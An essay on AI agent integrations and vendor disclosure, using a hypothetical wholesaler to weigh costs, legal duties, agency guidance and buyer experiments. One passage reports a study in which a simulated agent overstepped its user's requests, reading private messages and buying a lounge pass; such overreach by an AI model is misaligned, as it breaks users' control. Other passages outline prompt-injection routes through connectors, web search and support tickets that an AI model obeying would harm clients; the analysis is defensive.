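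Suppose the agent makes 30 lookups a day, each of which would take a clerk two minutes. Unrestricted search handles all of them, saving 20 hours over 20 working days, or $500 at $25 an hour. Upkeep costs $100 a month, which leaves a net saving of $400. The narrow functions handle 24 of the 30 lookups, which saves $400, and cost $150 a month to build and maintain, which leaves $250. Unrestricted search therefore saves $150 a month more.

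If a theft of customer records would cost the wholesaler $200,000, the extra $150 justifies an added risk of at most 0.075 percentage points a month, or about 0.9 a year. Opening 30 more routes is therefore worthwhile only if it causes less than one additional theft in 110 years. That seems unlikely, because prompt injection still works on current agents and unrestricted search lets any website supply the text. The wholesaler should replace web search with the two narrow functions and leave the other six lookups to a clerk, who will need about 12 minutes a day.

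## What must vendors tell clients, and what do they tell them now?

The wholesaler could decide about web search only because it knew what text the integration brings in and what it can send out. In most deployments, the vendor knows this and the client doesn't. A demonstration before the sale won't show the client how much access a token grants or whether an adapter drops fields. Yet the client bears much of the loss when something fails. After the thefts through Drift and Vercel, for example, customers had to find and replace their own passwords and keys.

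The main EU and US laws don't specifically require vendors to disclose integration risk, and official guidance on agents is voluntary. Most of the warnings vendors publish are too general to help a client choose between products.

### Why careful vendors may lose sales

The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose a carefully connected agent is worth $10,000 a year to a client and costs its vendor $8,000 a year to provide. A carelessly connected one is worth $4,000 a year after allowing for expected losses and costs $3,000 to provide.

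Clients who can't tell careful agents from careless ones will pay at most the average value, which is 4,000 + 6,000q dollars if a share q of the agents are careful. If half are careful, clients pay up to $7,000, which doesn't cover the careful vendors' costs, so those vendors leave. Clients then expect every remaining agent to be careless and pay no more than $4,000. Each sale of a careful agent would have created $2,000 of value for the client and vendor to share, but no such sales take place. With these numbers, careful vendors can stay only if they supply at least two-thirds of the market.

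Reputation and trial periods can prevent this outcome, and no one has measured whether careful agent vendors lose sales. Unlike Akerlof's car sellers, agent vendors also don't fully know what they are selling. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a business agent as a joint product of the platform and the client, neither of which can fully see what the other contributes. Suppliers add parts that neither may be able to inspect, so a vendor may have to investigate before it has anything to disclose.

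Disclosure also helps only if clients can believe it. A careless vendor can write "enterprise-grade security" as easily as a careful one. Akerlof pointed to guarantees and brand names as remedies, because a seller who uses them loses money or reputation when the goods are bad. Legal penalties for false or missing information can have a similar effect.

### What EU and US law requires

| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies | Does it cover the wholesaler's order agent? |
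|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 25 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems and, under Article 25, their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Not normally |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Incident reporting since 11 September 2026, user information from 11 December 2027 | Programs installed on its computers, but usually not a purely online service |
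| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products, including software | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Not for the wholesaler's own losses |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | Now | Yes, if the vendor's claims are misleading |

The AI Act's high-risk areas include employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. An agent that ranked job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but taking drinks orders isn't one of the areas.

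The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's tested accuracy and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. An integration that often returns old data would arguably be such a circumstance. The instructions must also cover maintenance and software updates and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. But the article doesn't list connections, permissions or suppliers among the required contents, so a provider could probably comply without naming every system its agent can reach.

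*Article 25* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its tools, services or components to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let providers who rely on other companies' parts meet their own obligations. The information goes to the provider, so the client sees only what the provider passes on. The rule exempts tools that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, which would include many of the MCP servers on GitHub.

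The EU's July 2026 amendment to Article 25 comes closer to requiring vendors to disclose integration risk. If the wholesaler began using its order agent to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would then have to tell the wholesaler about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. But a vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that clients must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

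The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason, and the law firm Cooley says it entered into force on 27 July. The instructions for Annex III systems, which include those used in employment, had been due in August 2026. The *Article 13* page at artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives December 2027 for these systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. Annex I covers regulated products such as machinery.

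Article 50 of the Act does apply to ordinary agents. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. Under this rule, a pub landlord would learn that an agent had answered the email, but not that it could also open the accounts. The Commission has described its thinking on regulating AI agents as preliminary.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers more everyday software. From December 2027, manufacturers must tell users what known or foreseeable circumstances could create significant cybersecurity risks and how long security support will last. They must also compile a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components), but they don't have to give it to users.

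The Act's reporting rules already apply. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, follow up within 72 hours, and inform the affected users. Because these duties begin only when the manufacturer finds out, a rule like this would have done little for Context.ai's users in the weeks when nobody at the company knew that the tokens had been taken.

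The Product Liability Directive covers compensation after harm. When a court decides whether software is defective, it must consider the software's instructions and warnings, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. This gives vendors a reason to warn about dangerous combinations. But only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, so the wholesaler couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of an order that shipped twice.

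In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A vendor would be taking a legal risk if it advertised "read-only" access to a mailbox when its token could also send email. Saying nothing about the token generally wouldn't carry that risk, unless the omission made another claim misleading. Clients can't sue under Section 5, so a client that loses money has to rely on its contract or other laws.

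### What security agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is the most detailed official advice on agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May 2026 jointly with the US National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The advice, which is not binding, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this would rule out letting an agent handle the wholesaler's refunds and perhaps letting it use the customer database.

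One of its hypothetical cases resembles the wholesaler's deployment. An organisation connects another company's scheduling component to its own customer-support agent without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's access to reach account functions, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The guidance advises developers and vendors to:

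- log what an agent does by default, in a form that people can read;
- keep a registry of trusted third-party components, and limit agents to approved tools and versions;
- write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because models choose persuasively described tools more often;
- provide a way to return to an earlier version of the agent that worked.

These recommendations cover how to build and run an agent, and include little about what to tell the buyer. The guidance also advises owners to use only components that they fully understand and whose risks they accept, including any outside processes a component might trigger. A client can hardly follow this advice unless the vendor describes the components, but the guidance doesn't recommend that vendors do so.

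The nearest thing to one is its advice to consult CISA's material on software bills of materials when buying an agent. Such a list could show that the wholesaler's agent contains a certain calendar library, and so whether a newly discovered flaw in that library affects the agent. It wouldn't normally show that the calendar token can read every employee's appointments, or which companies receive the data. A July follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends validating third-party tools, but again leaves this work to the organisation adopting the agent.

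The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations have policies for risks from third-party software and data, but doesn't prescribe a notice to clients. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developed with the NCSC, goes further by calling for the business operating an AI system to give users guidance on integrating and configuring it, including its limitations and possible failure modes. A vendor could satisfy this with a page about each integration, but faces no penalty under the code for ignoring it.

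### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues looked at how much vendors publish about safety when the law doesn't require it. They chose 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025 and recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the developers. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

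Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Enterprise agents, the kind a business is most likely to connect to its own systems, had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
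|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Support for MCP | 20 |

The fourth row matters most for integrations. A test of the model alone can't show what happens when an adapter drops an error flag or a calendar gains a "guests" field. Vendors were more willing to publish favorable results, and nine of the 30 reported scores on capability tests.

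A vendor with an empty entry may still have done testing. Enterprise vendors often share security reports privately with clients who sign a confidentiality agreement, and the index couldn't include those reports. The index also predates this year's products. But a small client may have only public information, and some of it lacks detail. HubSpot, for example, reports a penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in) of its Breeze agents but publishes neither the method nor the results.

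### Warnings, labels and shared responsibility

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest agent vendors, warn users about connected features. Privacy International quotes an Anthropic notice warning that an attacker could trick Claude into sending out data from connected services. The notice recommends that users "monitor Claude while using the feature" and stop it if it accesses data unexpectedly. OpenAI's notice for ChatGPT agent lists several safeguards but says they "don't eliminate all risks", and it also advises monitoring. Both companies may have changed the wording since.

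Privacy International objects that these companies sell agents by promoting their connections, then leave users to manage the danger. The objection is strongest for work the agent is meant to do unattended, because a clerk who has to watch it process 240 orders a day might as well enter them by hand. The notices also give no indication of how likely a leak is or which connections increase the risk.

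In February 2026, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features that use the network, with an explanation of what changes when someone turns the feature on. This is more useful than a paragraph in the documentation because the person sees it before granting access. But each label covers only one feature, and the danger often comes from a combination of capabilities. The label on a web feature would look the same whether or not the agent could also read customer records.

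Anthropic's connector documentation is more specific on one point, because it discloses that a connector's tools can change without a new review.

Many vendors also divide responsibility with the client. Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI, for instance, separates the platform, the application and its use, and assigns tasks such as staff training and setting access policies to the customer. This is reasonable because only the client can decide, for example, which of its clerks may issue refunds. It becomes unfair when a vendor hands over a task without the information needed to do it. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer optional safeguards and publish little about the built-in ones. Clients on such platforms have to choose their own safeguards without knowing much about those already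 in place.

### Microsoft's test of rival products

Sometimes the most specific disclosure comes from a competitor. In a white paper, Microsoft compared how four AI products handled files in SharePoint, its document store. On or before 18 May 2026, testers asked each product to summarise the same file under different protections.

| State of the file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
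|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Sensitive, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Encrypted, and the user has access | Read it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it |
| Encrypted, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Showed a preview |
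| Open in Excel, with extraction restricted | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |

Microsoft sells Copilot, and its white paper describes data leaving through other companies' connectors as "a business risk for Microsoft and its customers". The choice of tests favours Copilot. In the second row, testers had set the policy to block Copilot, so it isn't surprising that it blocked nothing else. The white paper also doesn't report how many times the testers repeated each request, and it recommends Copilot's own connectors as the safer option without a comparable test of them.

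The second row still matters because an administrator who had set such a policy might assume that it kept sensitive files away from every AI product, and would discover the mistake only by testing or by reading a competitor's marketing. The Excel result is more troubling because the products summarised a file whose settings were meant to prevent extraction.

The white paper also distinguishes federated connectors from synced ones, a difference that a product's name doesn't reveal. A federated connector fetches a file when someone asks for it, so SharePoint checks the user's permission at that moment. A synced connector copies files to the AI vendor's systems in advance. If the wholesaler removes a departing clerk's access to its price lists, the clerk may still be able to read them through a synced connector until the next update. A client therefore needs to know which kind it is buying and,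 if it is synced, how often the copies update.

### A second AI service behind the connector

A connector can also pass data to companies the client has never considered. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged 189 (39%) highly likely to call another AI service. The page is undated, but the directory passed that size between early May and the end of June 2026.

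Suppose the wholesaler's support-ticket connector includes a tool that summarises complaints. Claude sends the request to the ticket company, which passes the complaint to a model run by a third business. The wholesaler may have checked Anthropic's terms on storage and training, but those terms don't cover the data once it goes to the ticket company. The third business might keep the complaint longer or process it in another country. The ticket company could also switch models without visibly changing the connector.

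In PromptArmor's example, a search of meeting records through Zoom's connector may send the query to any of twelve AI subprocessors, which are companies that process data on Zoom's behalf. Zoom uses ten families of models.

The 39% figure includes any connector with at least one tool that appears to use AI. Only 386 of the 7,517 tools (5%) did, although they made up at least half of the tools in 54 connectors. A client could therefore avoid much of the exposure by switching off those tools if it knew which they were. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for this problem, assessed how likely each tool was to call another AI service but doesn't report tracking where the data went. A second AI service also isn't necessarily less careful with data than the first, so the 189 connectors are worth asking about but aren't confirmed leaks.

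Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives clients some help. A company that processes personal data on a client's behalf needs the client's authorisation before it brings in another processor, and if the authorisation is general, it must tell the client about any changes. The wholesaler may therefore have received a list of AI companies from its ticket supplier. The wholesaler would miss that list if it reviewed only the agent's vendor, and the list may not show which connector tool sends data to which company.

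### What a large buyer asked for

In April 2025, four months before the theft through Drift, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. Opet (2025) wrote that the bank's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut off some suppliers while it dealt with the threat.

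Opet objects mainly to how online services connect. Companies used to keep a barrier between their internal systems and the outside world, but now a token can link an outside service directly to internal data. Opet's example is an AI calendar service with "read only" access to company email, which is useful but exposes confidential messages if an attacker takes it over. The letter also criticises suppliers that gain privileged access without explicit consent, and suppliers that depend on other companies the customer can't see. PromptArmor's count suggests that such hidden dependencies are now common in at least one connector directory.

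In the letter, Opet calls for secure default settings, "transparency to risks" and controls that customers can manage themselves. Opet also asks for continuous evidence that protections work, because an annual compliance check can't show whether they still do. Continuous evidence would suit integrations, which can change several times between annual checks. But Opet gives no figures for the incidents and doesn't specify what suppliers should disclose. A bank also benefits if its suppliers bear more of the cost of security.

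Opet concludes that the best way to begin is for customers to reject these integration models until suppliers offer something better. JPMorganChase can make that threat because a supplier would lose a large contract. If the wholesaler did the same, it would probably just lose the use of the product. The wholesaler benefits from the bank's pressure if suppliers improve the product everyone buys, but not if they put better terms and useful documents into a private contract with the bank.

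## What should a disclosure of the trade-off contain?

For each integration, a client has to decide whether to connect the system, what permissions to grant, who will monitor the connection, and how to work without it. A useful disclosure contains the facts the client needs to make those decisions. The vendor should give these facts to every client, including those too small to negotiate for them.

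### Eight items and the decisions they serve

| What the vendor should state | Decision it serves | Why the client needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Every integration, its supplier, and any company the supplier passes data to | Whether to connect | A client can't check a company it has never heard of |
| What each integration can read and change | Permissions | A token may allow more than the tools the client has switched on |
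| Which tasks stop if it fails | Working without it | Staff need their own logins before an outage starts |
| Where the vendor's trace ends | Who watches | Past that point, only the supplier may have records |
| Who diagnoses faults, and how fast | Who watches | Vendor and supplier may otherwise each refer the client to the other |
| How the client learns of changes | Permissions, who watches | An approval covers only what the supplier offered that day |
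| Who can cancel each credential | Working without it | A thief may keep access through a credential the client can't cancel |
| What a simpler design would lose | Whether to connect | A risk is hard to judge without knowing what it buys |

The list of integrations should include features built into the host application. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* explains that web search, uploaded files and stored memories can bring in text from outsiders or hold private data before anyone turns on a connector.

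The second item works best as one table for the whole deployment, because a client might not foresee from separate descriptions what two connectors could do together. In one of PromptArmor's examples, a customer's support ticket could cause an agent to reply with a confidential internal article. The vendor should also explain what "read-only" means in each case, because an agent that only reads email may still download an attachment containing malware.

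A vendor's promise to respond to faults within an hour may mean only that someone will acknowledge the message. The vendor should also commit to a deadline for identifying the responsible party, and the contract should state how to decide who is responsible.

Vendors have little reason to volunteer the last item, because a smaller deployment probably earns them less.

### A model disclosure for the wholesaler

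Suppose the vendor offers the wholesaler a choice between all 12 integrations and a smaller design with six: email, support tickets, the customer database, orders, inventory and carrier tracking. The first page of its disclosure could look like this, with invented staff times:

| | 12 integrations | 6 integrations |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials to look after | 24 | 12 |
| Pairs of integrations | 66 | 15 |
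| Possible routes for stealing customer records | 4×5×3 = 60 | 3×4×2 = 24 |
| Hours a month with at least one integration down | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Can the agent move money? | Yes, refunds to the card that paid | No |
| Extra staff work | None | 3 hours 40 minutes a day |

| Function lost in the smaller design | What staff do instead | Time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Look up products and addresses | 60 minutes |
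| Accounts | Check unpaid balances before accepting orders on credit | 60 minutes |
| Calendar | Book delivery slots | 60 minutes |
| File store | Find price lists and templates | 20 minutes |
| Payments | Issue refunds | 20 minutes |
| Team chat | Check the agent's queue for problems | Little, but they notice problems later |

The rest of the page would set out the terms:

- The vendor's trace ends where a request reaches an outside supplier. Suppliers receive the trace identifier but may not store it.
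- The vendor starts work on a fault within one working hour and names the responsible party within one working day. It can't promise when a supplier will finish a repair.
- New tools and wider inputs stay off until the wholesaler's administrator approves them. A supplier can still change how an existing tool behaves without notice.
- The administrator can cancel the agent's own tokens. Only the operator of each MCP server can cancel the credential that the server holds, and the vendor supplies a night-time contact for each one.
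- If the agent stops, two clerks with six spare hours each can enter 144 of the usual 240 daily orders.

The vendor should print its assumptions beside the figures. The hours are based on each service being available 99.9% of the time and on outages being independent. They also include time when any integration is down, even if the task doesn't need it. Finding a late parcel uses three integrations, so that task loses 2.2 hours a month in either design.

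The routes are possible combinations, so 60% fewer of them doesn't mean a 60% lower chance of a breach. The count also depends on the wholesaler's settings, such as a calendar that accepts no outside invitations, which can change, so the page needs a date.

Even with these notes, a two-column comparison could mislead the wholesaler. Removing web search alone cuts the routes from 60 to 30, and removing the accounts as well cuts them to 24. None of the difference comes from the calendar, file store, team chat or payments, though each has credentials to protect and the payments integration can move money.

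A third design would keep the other 11 integrations and replace web search with the two narrow lookup functions described earlier. It would have 30 routes and leave staff with about 12 minutes of lookups a day instead of 3 hours 40 minutes. The vendor should therefore show the effect of removing each integration separately, or the wholesaler may give up its calendar and gain almost nothing.

### Do security labels change what people buy?

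Most experiments on security labels involve household devices. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 2,918 UK adults to choose between hypothetical cameras, televisions, thermostats and wearables, some with a security label.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues showed 50 US participants three versions of a $60 smart speaker. One label listed protective practices, one listed risky practices, and one disclosed nothing. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because they believed their answers could determine a real discount coupon.

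In *Using an SBOM to Mitigate a Lemons Market*, Caven, Ma and colleagues gave 599 people $15 each to buy a product from Amazon listings and told them they would keep any money left over.

The experiment closest to business software is in Wissel's *Firm Compliance and Governance of Open Source Software Activities* (2024). Wissel asked 105 people involved in choosing software suppliers to pick between hypothetical offers. The offers differed in cost, the supplier's record, and whether the supplier had a certificate for complying with open-source licences.

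| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Best grade (A) or no label | Odds of choosing the device 3.6 times as high |
| | Worst grade (G) or no label | 0.84 times as high |
| | Premium or standard functions | 11.8 times as high |
| Emami-Naeini and colleagues | Protective practices or no information | Would pay $33.63 more |
| | Risky practices or no information | Would pay $22.83 less |
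| Caven and colleagues | Labels or no label | No significant difference overall; security-aware buyers paid 11.3% more than the unlabelled group |
| Wissel | Certificate from an outside auditor or none | Odds of choosing the supplier 3.6 times as high |
| | Self-issued certificate or none | 2.5 times as high |
| | Extensive relevant experience or none | 13.5 times as high |

Security information influenced choices in most of these experiments, but useful functions and a supplier's experience mattered more. Security information had the weakest overall effect in the experiment where people spent real money. The products and labels also differed, so this doesn't prove that the effects measured in the other experiments are too large.

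Two of the results seem to conflict. Emami-Naeini and colleagues found that people valued a speaker less when its label disclosed risky practices. But in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a factual label doubled the odds that people would choose the device over an unlabelled one, even though the label disclosed a short support period and data sharing with third parties.

One possible reason is that Emami-Naeini and colleagues analysed only participants who correctly answered every question about what the label meant. If so, a vendor could make a risky agent look reassuring by describing it in neutral technical terms. "Can send email to any address, including attachments from your file store" is harder to misread than the name of a permission scope.

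Business buyers also want to know about more than security. In *Strategic signaling through cloud service certifications* (Lansing, Siegfried and colleagues, 2019), 113 company representatives and 317 consumers weighed ten assurances that a cloud certificate might offer. Both groups cared most about privacy, security and availability, but companies were especially likely to want fair contracts and legal compliance as well. A label designed for a smart speaker would therefore leave out much of what the wholesaler needs.

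Wissel's results are the most applicable here because the participants choose suppliers as part of their work. But unlike a licence certificate, which is good news about a supplier, an honest list of integrations also contains bad news. None of these experiments tested how buyers react to a list of what an agent can read, change and send.

### When to disclose

The wholesaler needs the first disclosure before the sale, while it can still choose a smaller design or another vendor. Attaching that disclosure to the contract gives the vendor something to lose if the disclosure is false.

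Each new integration calls for an update to the whole table, because its effect depends on what is already connected. A second mailbox would double the wholesaler's routes from 60 to 120, which a page about the mailbox alone wouldn't show.

When an update widens an integration's authority, as with the calendar's "guests" field, the notice has to arrive before the change takes effect. A corrected typo in a tool description can wait for a weekly list.

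After an incident, clients need to know which credentials and data the attacker could reach, what to revoke, and which passwords to replace. The vendor should put speed ahead of completeness but mark what it hasn't yet confirmed. If Salesloft had marked its first statement on the Drift theft as provisional, the clients that statement left out might have replaced their keys sooner.

### Executives, administrators and end users

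An executive who approves the purchase needs a single page covering the comparison of designs, the worst single action the agent could take, and the work that would stop in an outage. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, found that 500 participants at first expected detailed labels to help them most, but moved towards simpler ones once they had to compare products. An article in Lawfare proposes a "window sticker" for software, modelled on the one on new cars in the United States, that would show a product's overall security performance in a single view. A single grade would suit integrations badly, though, because the same connector can be harmless in one deployment and open 60 new routes in another.

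Administrators need the full list of suppliers, permissions, credentials and contacts, and a diagram would help them read it. In another experiment by Caven, Ma and colleagues, 52 people answered 23 questions about which devices on a network could communicate. Median accuracy was 100% for those who used a diagram and 78% for those who read the same rules as text. The diagram group also took almost a third less time.

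End users such as the wholesaler's clerks need to know what the agent must never do, whom to call when it does something odd, and what an action will change before they approve it. But even a clear approval prompt is weak protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

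Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to approve each action still allowed 40% of the seven excessive ones. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of that group later without random assignment. Clerks following company rules might also be stricter than people running imaginary errands. Still, the administrator should block the actions that no clerk needs to approve. Approvals for the rest can have limits. Conleash, a system tested with 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only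 within set boundaries on the tool and its inputs.

### Objections to disclosure

Attackers can use details such as the address of an unprotected server, the location of stored tokens or an unfixed flaw, and the attackers at Binance benefited from knowing who worked with whom. A client can decide whether to connect its accounts without these details, but it needs to know that the agent can read every customer's balance. Attackers can often learn this by becoming customers, so keeping it secret offers little protection. The vendor can publish what its standard integrations do, give each client its own list in confidence, and tell affected clients about an unfixed flaw along with a way to avoid it.

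The objection that people ignore warnings applies more to prompts that appear many times a day, as Yan's results suggest, than to a document that an administrator reads once before a purchase, when refusing is still easy. Even then, Caven and colleagues' shopping experiment suggests that many buyers won't respond to security information, though the minority who care about it may. A vendor therefore can't rely on disclosure to make a product safe, and its default settings have to protect clients who never read the disclosure.

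The evidence that honest vendors may lose sales is more troubling. Participants in Emami-Naeini and colleagues' study valued a speaker whose maker disclosed risky practices at $22.83 less than one whose maker disclosed nothing. Of the 50, 15 said they assumed the product without a disclosure was much like others on the market. A vendor that admits its agent can leak data could likewise lose a sale to a rival that has the same flaw but doesn't disclose it.

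*Improving Customer Compatibility with Tradeoff Transparency* reports a much larger field experiment, run under different conditions, that found no such penalty. It covered 393,036 people considering a credit card from a national bank. Showing them each card's drawbacks had no significant effect on how many opened an account, though it changed which cards they chose. Among those who opened an account, the ones shown the drawbacks spent 9.9% more a month and were 20.5% less likely to cancel.

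The bank was comparing its own cards, much as the wholesaler's vendor would compare its own 12-integration design with its six-integration one. Disclosing trade-offs between a company's own products looks commercially safe, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a vendor admits a risk that its competitors hide.

Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend mandatory labels for this reason, though they note an estimate that labelling could cost a device maker between $4,000 and $700,000. Buyers can get part of the benefit without a law by sending every bidder the same questions and treating a blank answer as a bad one. CISA has published a guide with questions for organisations buying software. An outside audit could also help an honest vendor stand out. *Certification of Open Source Software Compliance* (2026), the journal version of Wissel's experiment, concludes that self-certification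 can be a viable substitute. Self-certification may be a viable substitute for winning a contract, but careless vendors can also certify themselves.

Finally, after a theft, a vendor could point to the disclosure and argue that the client accepted the risk. This is fair only if the client had a real choice, such as whether to let the agent issue refunds. CISA's guidance for software makers starts from the principle that they should "take ownership of customer security outcomes", and a vendor that only gives a warning hasn't done that.

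### Risks to remove instead of disclosing

If a vendor can fix a problem at reasonable cost without taking away anything the client uses, it should fix it. For the wholesaler's agent, this would include:

- tokens with more permissions than the task needs, where the supplier offers narrower ones;
- MCP servers that accept requests from anyone on the internet;
- access tokens and passwords in logs;
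- refunds and order releases that a retry can repeat;
- adapters that drop error flags or pass on outdated data;
- protective settings that are off by default, as Vercel's "sensitive" marking was.

Even if a page listed these faults accurately, the product would still be badly built. Until the vendor fixes the faults, it should disclose them to clients and give a repair date.

Other risks come with the work. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read text from strangers and send replies, which leaves it open to prompt injection. The vendor can reduce this risk by restricting which records the agent can read and whom it can write to, but can't eliminate it without giving the job back to the clerks. The wholesaler should get to decide whether to accept the remaining risk before it connects the mailbox.
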